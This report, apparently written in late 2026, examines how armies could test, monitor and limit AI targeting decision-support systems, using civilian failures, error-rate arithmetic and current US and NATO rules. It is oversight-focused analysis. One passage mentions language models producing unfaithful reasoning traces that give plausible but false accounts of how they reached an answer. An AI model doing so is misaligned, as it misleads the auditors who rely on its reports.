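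Patterns of error are also hard to see from a single site. No hospital saw more than two of the six Therac-25 overdoses, and AECL, which knew of others, told staff at Yakima and reportedly at Tyler that there had been none. A headquarters that finds one odd nomination may likewise attribute it to chance. If twenty headquarters each found one on the same day, someone reading all the reports might suspect a faulty update.

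Repairs can also be too narrow. After its 2011 loss, Knight addressed only one misuse of test data. An army that responded to Minab by correcting one record, or even every school's record, would still have clinics and markets on its target lists.

### Where the comparison weakens

Five features affect how well a field can learn from such errors.

| Field | True outcome known? | Duty to investigate? | Realistic tests repeatable? | Opponent changes conditions? | Possible to stop at once? |
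|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Usually, but injuries can take months to appear | Weak in the 1980s | Yes, on the same machine | No | Yes, but an overdose takes under a second |
| Share trading | Yes, almost at once | The regulator can investigate | Yes, with test orders | Partly, because other traders react | Yes, by disconnecting |
| Airliners | Yes | Yes, for accidents and serious incidents | Largely, in simulators | No | Not in the air |
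| Test cars | Yes | The safety board can investigate | Largely, by replaying sensor data | No | Usually, by braking |
| Sepsis prediction | Mostly, from later records | Mostly voluntary studies | Yes, on patient records | No | Yes |
| Military decision support | Often not | Forces investigate themselves and may withhold the findings | Partly, in exercises | Yes | Before launch, but rarely after |

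The biggest difference is that a military system faces an opponent who adapts. Hager could reproduce the fault by typing the same entries again, and a patient's body does not adapt to a repaired machine. An enemy who notices that his launchers are being found will move or disguise them. A repair to a recognition model may therefore stop working even if the engineers did everything right, and old test results become less useful faster than they do in a hospital.

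Unknown outcomes are nearly as serious a problem. A strike that kills a wrongly identified man in his house may stay in the records as a success, whereas an airliner crash is clearly a failure.

A commander can usually delay a strike on a fixed building for a day while engineers look for a fault in the decision-support system, an advantage that pilots in mid-flight do not have. Knight Capital's staff could also have disconnected their order router, but they lost 45 minutes, partly because nobody had decided beforehand when to disconnect it. A headquarters with no rule for when to stop using a system could keep approving targets from one it already suspects is faulty.

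### Can armed forces learn from investigations?

Aviation became safe over decades as investigators examined accidents and published their findings. Investigation is an international obligation, and other countries can take part. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records, for example, that Australia appointed a representative to the Lion Air inquiry. Sceptics can fairly object that armies cannot learn this way in war, because they keep their failures secret and use their systems intensively only in rare campaigns, which leaves them few cases to study.

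A flaw that causes one wrong recommendation in 10,000 would appear about 23 times in 227,091 cases, the size of the sepsis study. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, it would appear 1.3 times on average, with a 27% chance of not appearing at all. If the army learned the truth about only one target in five, the chance that nobody would see the flaw rises to 77%.

Secrecy is a weaker objection, because the people who most need the findings are the system's users, and an army can tell them without telling the public. Leveson and Turner described a military scheme of this kind in 1993. Contractors who built space systems for the US Air Force had to give users and operators a report on each system's hazards and keep it up to date throughout the system's life. The report listed every safety-related failure in testing, earlier accidents with similar hardware, and what the contractor had done about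 each. Leveson and Turner thought the scheme impractical for commercial products but suggested that regulators might require something similar.

Armed forces have also investigated failures in weapons and warning systems in detail, as in the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown and NORAD's search for the faulty chip behind its false warnings. Civilian companies are often secretive too, and Leveson and Turner note that they hide the details of serious engineering mistakes for fear of lawsuits and lost business.

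A duty to investigate does not guarantee that anyone learns in time, either. The flight before Lion Air 610 counted as a serious incident under Indonesian law, so KNKT should have investigated it. But the captain's report was incomplete, he filed it outside office hours, and the airline's safety department did not process it until the next day. The investigation of the crash itself took a year, during which the second aircraft crashed.

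The sceptics are therefore right that armies cannot copy aviation's record, which rests on far more use and on failures that are hard to hide. Military investigations can still improve reliability, but the Air Force scheme and the two inquiries dealt with visible failures in physical systems, such as a faulty chip or a downed aircraft. For targeting software, someone first has to look for failures by checking a sample of strikes recorded as successes.

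## Ways to detect and contain errors

Reviewing past strikes can reveal a flaw, but perhaps only after it has killed someone, so armies also test their systems before using them. A test with no errors is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to assume.

### What a clean test proves

If a system's error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

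(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n* when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred error-free trials therefore support an error rate below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

In a campaign of 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. A single mistake raises that limit to about 1.6%. If the developers then repair the fault, they have a new system and strictly need 300 new trials.

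The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from ten drone flights are closer to ten trials than to 300, because the light, terrain and vehicles barely change within a flight. Ten trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 26%.

Test results are weaker evidence of a model's reliability when the data it processes in use differ from the test data, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose a model labels 300 desert images correctly, but a fifth of the images it later processes show towns. The test supports an error rate below 1% in the desert, but the model might mislabel every image of a town. The overall error rate could therefore be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

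President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't intended for. Clean trials are evidence of reliability, but not of robustness.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be a poor basis for testing a system meant for another. Engineers also find it hard to prove mathematically that a probabilistic system is reliable, so they depend on simulations and operational tests, which provide only partial evidence. SIPRI's advice to train on recent, local examples that include minorities therefore applies to tests too, provided the test examples were not used in training.

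Strictly speaking, each model update resets the count of clean trials to zero. If a vendor updated its model every month, testers would need 30,000 new trials a month to keep supporting the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. They can reduce this work by running the old and new versions on the same 30,000 recent cases. If the two versions agree on 98% of the cases, people need to examine only the 600 where they differ. Examining these will reveal errors that the update introduced, but not errors that both versions make.

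Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so testers should know when to retest it. But the White House also wants the most advanced models to be available "without delay", which would give testers more changes to examine.

### Declining to answer

Designers can also make software hold back when it is likely to be wrong. They set a threshold, and the system passes any case that scores below it to an analyst without a label. If the scores are well calibrated, a score of *s* means a 1 − *s* chance of error. Declining to answer makes sense when

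(1 − *s*)*L* > *c*,

where *L* is the harm from an error that the analyst would have caught and *c* is the cost of the analyst's time. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 0.95.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 detections, 600 score 0.98, 300 score 0.85 and 100 score 0.60. On average, 12 of the first group, 45 of the second and 40 of the third are wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, the software labels only the 600, and the number of wrong labels falls from 97 to 12, but analysts then have to examine the other 400, which takes 33 hours at five minutes each. A commander who is short of analysts will be tempted to lower the threshold, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

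Filtering labels by confidence score fails if the scores are wrong, as they were in the Air Force's 2021 test, so each unit needs to set the threshold from local results. To support a claim that fewer than 2% of the labels above the threshold are wrong, the unit needs about 150 local examples that score above it, with no mistakes. Copying another unit's threshold is risky, as the results for Epic's hospital sepsis model showed.

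### Sources, dates and expiry

A confident label that has gone out of date can still pass a threshold. To catch such labels, every item needs a record of its source, the date of the observation behind it, and the earlier items it came from. These details have to stay attached as a detection becomes a map symbol, a nomination and a line in a commander's summary. The software can then count two entries from the same satellite image as one piece of evidence.

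Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon keep logs and preserve language models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, so that people can audit the models' outputs. They also suggest that the Pentagon buy only systems whose traces are faithful. An unfaithful trace can give a plausible explanation that does not match how the model reached its answer.

The system should also store the date of the last observation and calculate a record's age from that date, not from the last review. At Minab, the date of the last review could have looked recent even though the satellite images were old. Adding observation dates to an old database takes a lot of work, because someone has to find or estimate each date that earlier staff did not record.

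With those dates in place, an expiry rule can remove a record from the target list when it reaches a set age. The limit might be hours for a parked launcher and years for a runway. The table below assumes that there are 10,000 building records, that 1% of the buildings change use each year, and that analysts work 250 days a year and notice every change.

| Time between rechecks | Outdated records at any moment, on average | Rechecks per working day |
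|---|---|---|
| 5 years | About 250 | 8 |
| 2 years | About 100 | 20 |
| 1 year | About 50 | 40 |
| 6 months | About 25 | 80 |

Halving the number of outdated records doubles the work of checking them all. An army could recheck records most often where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians, for example every six months for buildings in towns and every five years for isolated bunkers.

When a target expires, the system has to block it, not just add a warning, since commanders reportedly approved old targets in Iran despite alerts. Commanders may need a way to override the block in an emergency. Requiring a name and a reason for each target will make it harder for an officer to override hundreds of blocks at once.

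### A second source

Software can also compare each target with a source that wasn't used to nominate it, such as a public map or a health ministry's list of clinics. For example, a list of 1,000 targets might include ten civilian sites by mistake. If the map shows 90% of civilian sites and wrongly marks 1% of military sites as civilian, the comparison will flag about nine of the ten mistakes and ten genuine targets. Analysts can then find nine mistakes by examining about 19 targets instead of 1,000.

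The best evidence for this method comes from 1980, when staff checked direct sensor data and recognised that missile warnings were false. The comparison takes little effort, but someone has to resolve each disagreement, and the target should stay off the list until they do. The check fails if both sources share an origin, for example if the map's makers copied the military's own labels.

### Monitoring in use

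Once a system is in service, a unit can look for errors by sampling. Each week it might draw 50 outputs at random, including ones that nobody questioned, and check by other means whether they were right. If 4% of outputs are normally wrong, it will find two errors a week on average, and it could investigate whenever it finds six or more. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 1.4% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 16%, the unit would have an 83% chance of finding at least six in the first week. The sample has to include images in which the software flagged nothing, or the unit will never count what the software missed.

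Finding out whether an output was correct may take another drone flight or be impossible. Comparing incoming data with the test data is easier. If 2% of the test images showed snow and 40% of this week's images do, the software can warn its users before anyone knows whether it has made a mistake. Users can't infer from the warning how many outputs are wrong, but they can use it to decide which ones to sample first.

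Monitoring helps only if someone turns its results into clear instructions, which did not happen with the Israeli data on Patriot in 1991. CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists, operations analysts and testing experts, who may be better able to interpret any changes. In a post on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo connect bias in military AI to the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians. This duty lasts throughout an operation, so it is hard to meet with one test at the start.

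### Limits on use

A commander can restrict a system to the conditions in which it has passed its tests. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use decision-support software, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions and acceptable risks change. The software can enforce some of these limits, for example by blocking the labeling of images from an untested region.

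If a model is right 70% of the time in clear weather and 25% of the time in snow, and a fifth of its images show snow, its overall accuracy is 61%. Switching it off in snow raises its accuracy to 70%, but analysts then have to do a fifth of the work without help, possibly on the days when the enemy chooses to move.

The number of targets the software nominates needs a limit too. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours and take half an hour per target can check 160 targets a day. If the software nominates 500 a day, either 340 have to wait or every review gets shorter. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the cognitive capacities of their users, and a daily cap is a simple way to do that.

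Staff also need to know in advance when to stop using a system altogether, which Knight Capital's staff did not know. For example, a headquarters could set a rule to suspend a recognition model after two confirmed misidentifications of the same kind in one week, and could practise working without the model.

### Certification, incident reports and responsibility

CSET recommends regularly certifying the units that use decision-support software. This makes sense because a program's safety depends partly on how its users work. A certificate should also lapse when the model changes or the unit moves to a new region. The exercises needed for certification take time, and a unit under pressure may treat the process as paperwork.

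CSET would also require operators involved in lethal operations to pass an exam for an official qualification. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want commanders and technical staff to learn how these systems fail, too. The White House ordered a national security curriculum on AI within 120 days, covering the technology's limitations as well as its capabilities. An exam would be most informative if it included planted errors, because an officer who can describe automation bias may still approve the wrong target.

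Incident reports help find flaws that no single unit could identify. CSET proposes a responsible AI officer in each unit, who would record system flaws and users' mistakes and report them to a higher authority. The services already have similar procedures for accidents. The reports should include near misses, meaning errors that someone caught in time. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong nominations, there are four near misses for every error that gets through, so recording both gives five times as many cases to study as recording only the errors that get through. Operators will report their own mistakes only if they do not expect to be punished for honest ones.

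Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. They also want decision-support systems to undergo legal review as a "means or method of warfare", as new weapons do. The ICRC holds that such software should support human decisions about force, not replace them.

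An officer named as responsible has a strong reason to ask questions, but she cannot answer for a database she has no power to correct. To avoid the confusion reported at Minab over who was checking the data, an army would need to name different people to keep the data current, approve software updates, and hold the authority to switch the system off. Otherwise the last officer in the chain may take the blame for other people's mistakes.

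### The rules in December 2026

Current US rules do not require most of these safeguards for decision-support software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before forces use it. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but since the 2026 defence act the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

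The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that the Pentagon does not consider "weapon systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It therefore excludes software that only recommends a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would put target selection under serious review, but a loose definition could also require three senior officials to approve a fuel calculator.

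Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a new review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days, though the White House requires their publication only "where appropriate".

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act comes closest to a general testing rule. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), it became law on 18 December 2025 and set up a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The team has until 1 June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. If it meets that deadline, it will finish the assessments 22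 months after the war with Iran began. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress and the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime.

Section 1533 defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems still in research or testing. Maven clearly qualifies, but a specialised model that 50 analysts use to choose targets may not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that Congress set no minimum level of performance. The team could therefore complete every assessment on time, and the department could still keep a system that is often wrong.

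Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions. The same article describes a Senate committee bill that would give the office more to do, including checking that AI systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

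Two versions of the 2027 defence bill would go further than current rules. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed one by mid-October. The House committee's text would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The text also calls for procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

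The Senate committee's version is more detailed and would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, a way for operators to intervene, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use those records to find where an error began. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks without explaining what that would look like. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a target might therefore argue that he has met the requirement.

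A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, had not yet passed. It includes sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on a repository for test and evaluation.

Other governments also rely on broad standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that British policy, set out in Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility. These phrases don't specify how many errors are acceptable.

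Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want much stricter rules. In a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states had ensured, among other things, reliable data, meaningful human control and traceable outputs. A moratorium would stop AI targeting errors, but armies would go back to methods whose error rates are also largely unknown. The Belgrade embassy bombing showed that those methods can fail in the same way as at Minab.

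### Speed against checking

Critics of such rules object that checks take time and that delays kill people too. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019 and supports using AI to select targets, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. If nobody finds a missile launcher in that data, it can kill soldiers or civilians the next day. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared in his AI strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

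Others reply that a fast wrong decision gains nothing, because it wastes the missile, leaves the real target untouched, and causes deaths that may turn allies and the public against the war. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, said that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to Puresource News. Similarly, Aftergood (2016) reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* that a Pentagon targeting manual from that year warns that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

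Checking targets before a strike can prevent wrong strikes, but the delay can also let real targets escape. In a hypothetical set of 100 vehicles nominated as mobile launchers, ten are misidentified. An immediate attack hits 90 launchers and ten other vehicles. If a check stops eight of the ten errors but takes long enough for 20% of the real launchers to escape, the force hits 72 launchers and two other vehicles. The check prevents eight wrong strikes but lets 18 launchers escape, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as much harm as an escaped launcher.

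Checking is easier to justify when the targets are fixed buildings. If only 1% of the real targets become unavailable during the check, the force loses about one good strike and still avoids eight bad ones. Roughly 9,000 of the targets in the Iran campaign were not dynamic, and the objection that checking takes too long was probably weak for those.

Many checks also take little or no time during a battle. Armies can run most tests before a war, and software can compare a coordinate with a map in seconds. Even Rosen and Anderson-Samways's requirement that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage may be feasible. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, four ten-minute reviews per target would take about 227 hours, or 28 eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, the number Maven can reportedly process, the same reviews would take more than 400 shifts.

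Speed and reliability can sometimes improve together. In case studies published in 2026, CSET recommends passing operational feedback to software engineers and concludes that such steps could responsibly accelerate AI adoption. Engineers who hear about a fault the same day can repair it sooner, although someone still has to test the repair.

The law also limits how far commanders can trade accuracy for speed. They have to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that creates its own time pressure by choosing a faster method of war cannot use that pressure to excuse skipping precautions. This seems right for a fixed building on a list that staff had weeks to prepare, but it is less clearly right for a launcher about to fire, because the enemy sets the deadline.

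Trials and strike logs could settle much of the disagreement. A trial that compares crews with and without the software could also compare crews with and without a particular check, against both fixed and moving targets. The most important unknown is how many targets disappear for each extra minute of checking. Strike logs from Iran could provide an estimate if they record when staff nominated each target, when the weapon arrived and whether the target was still there.
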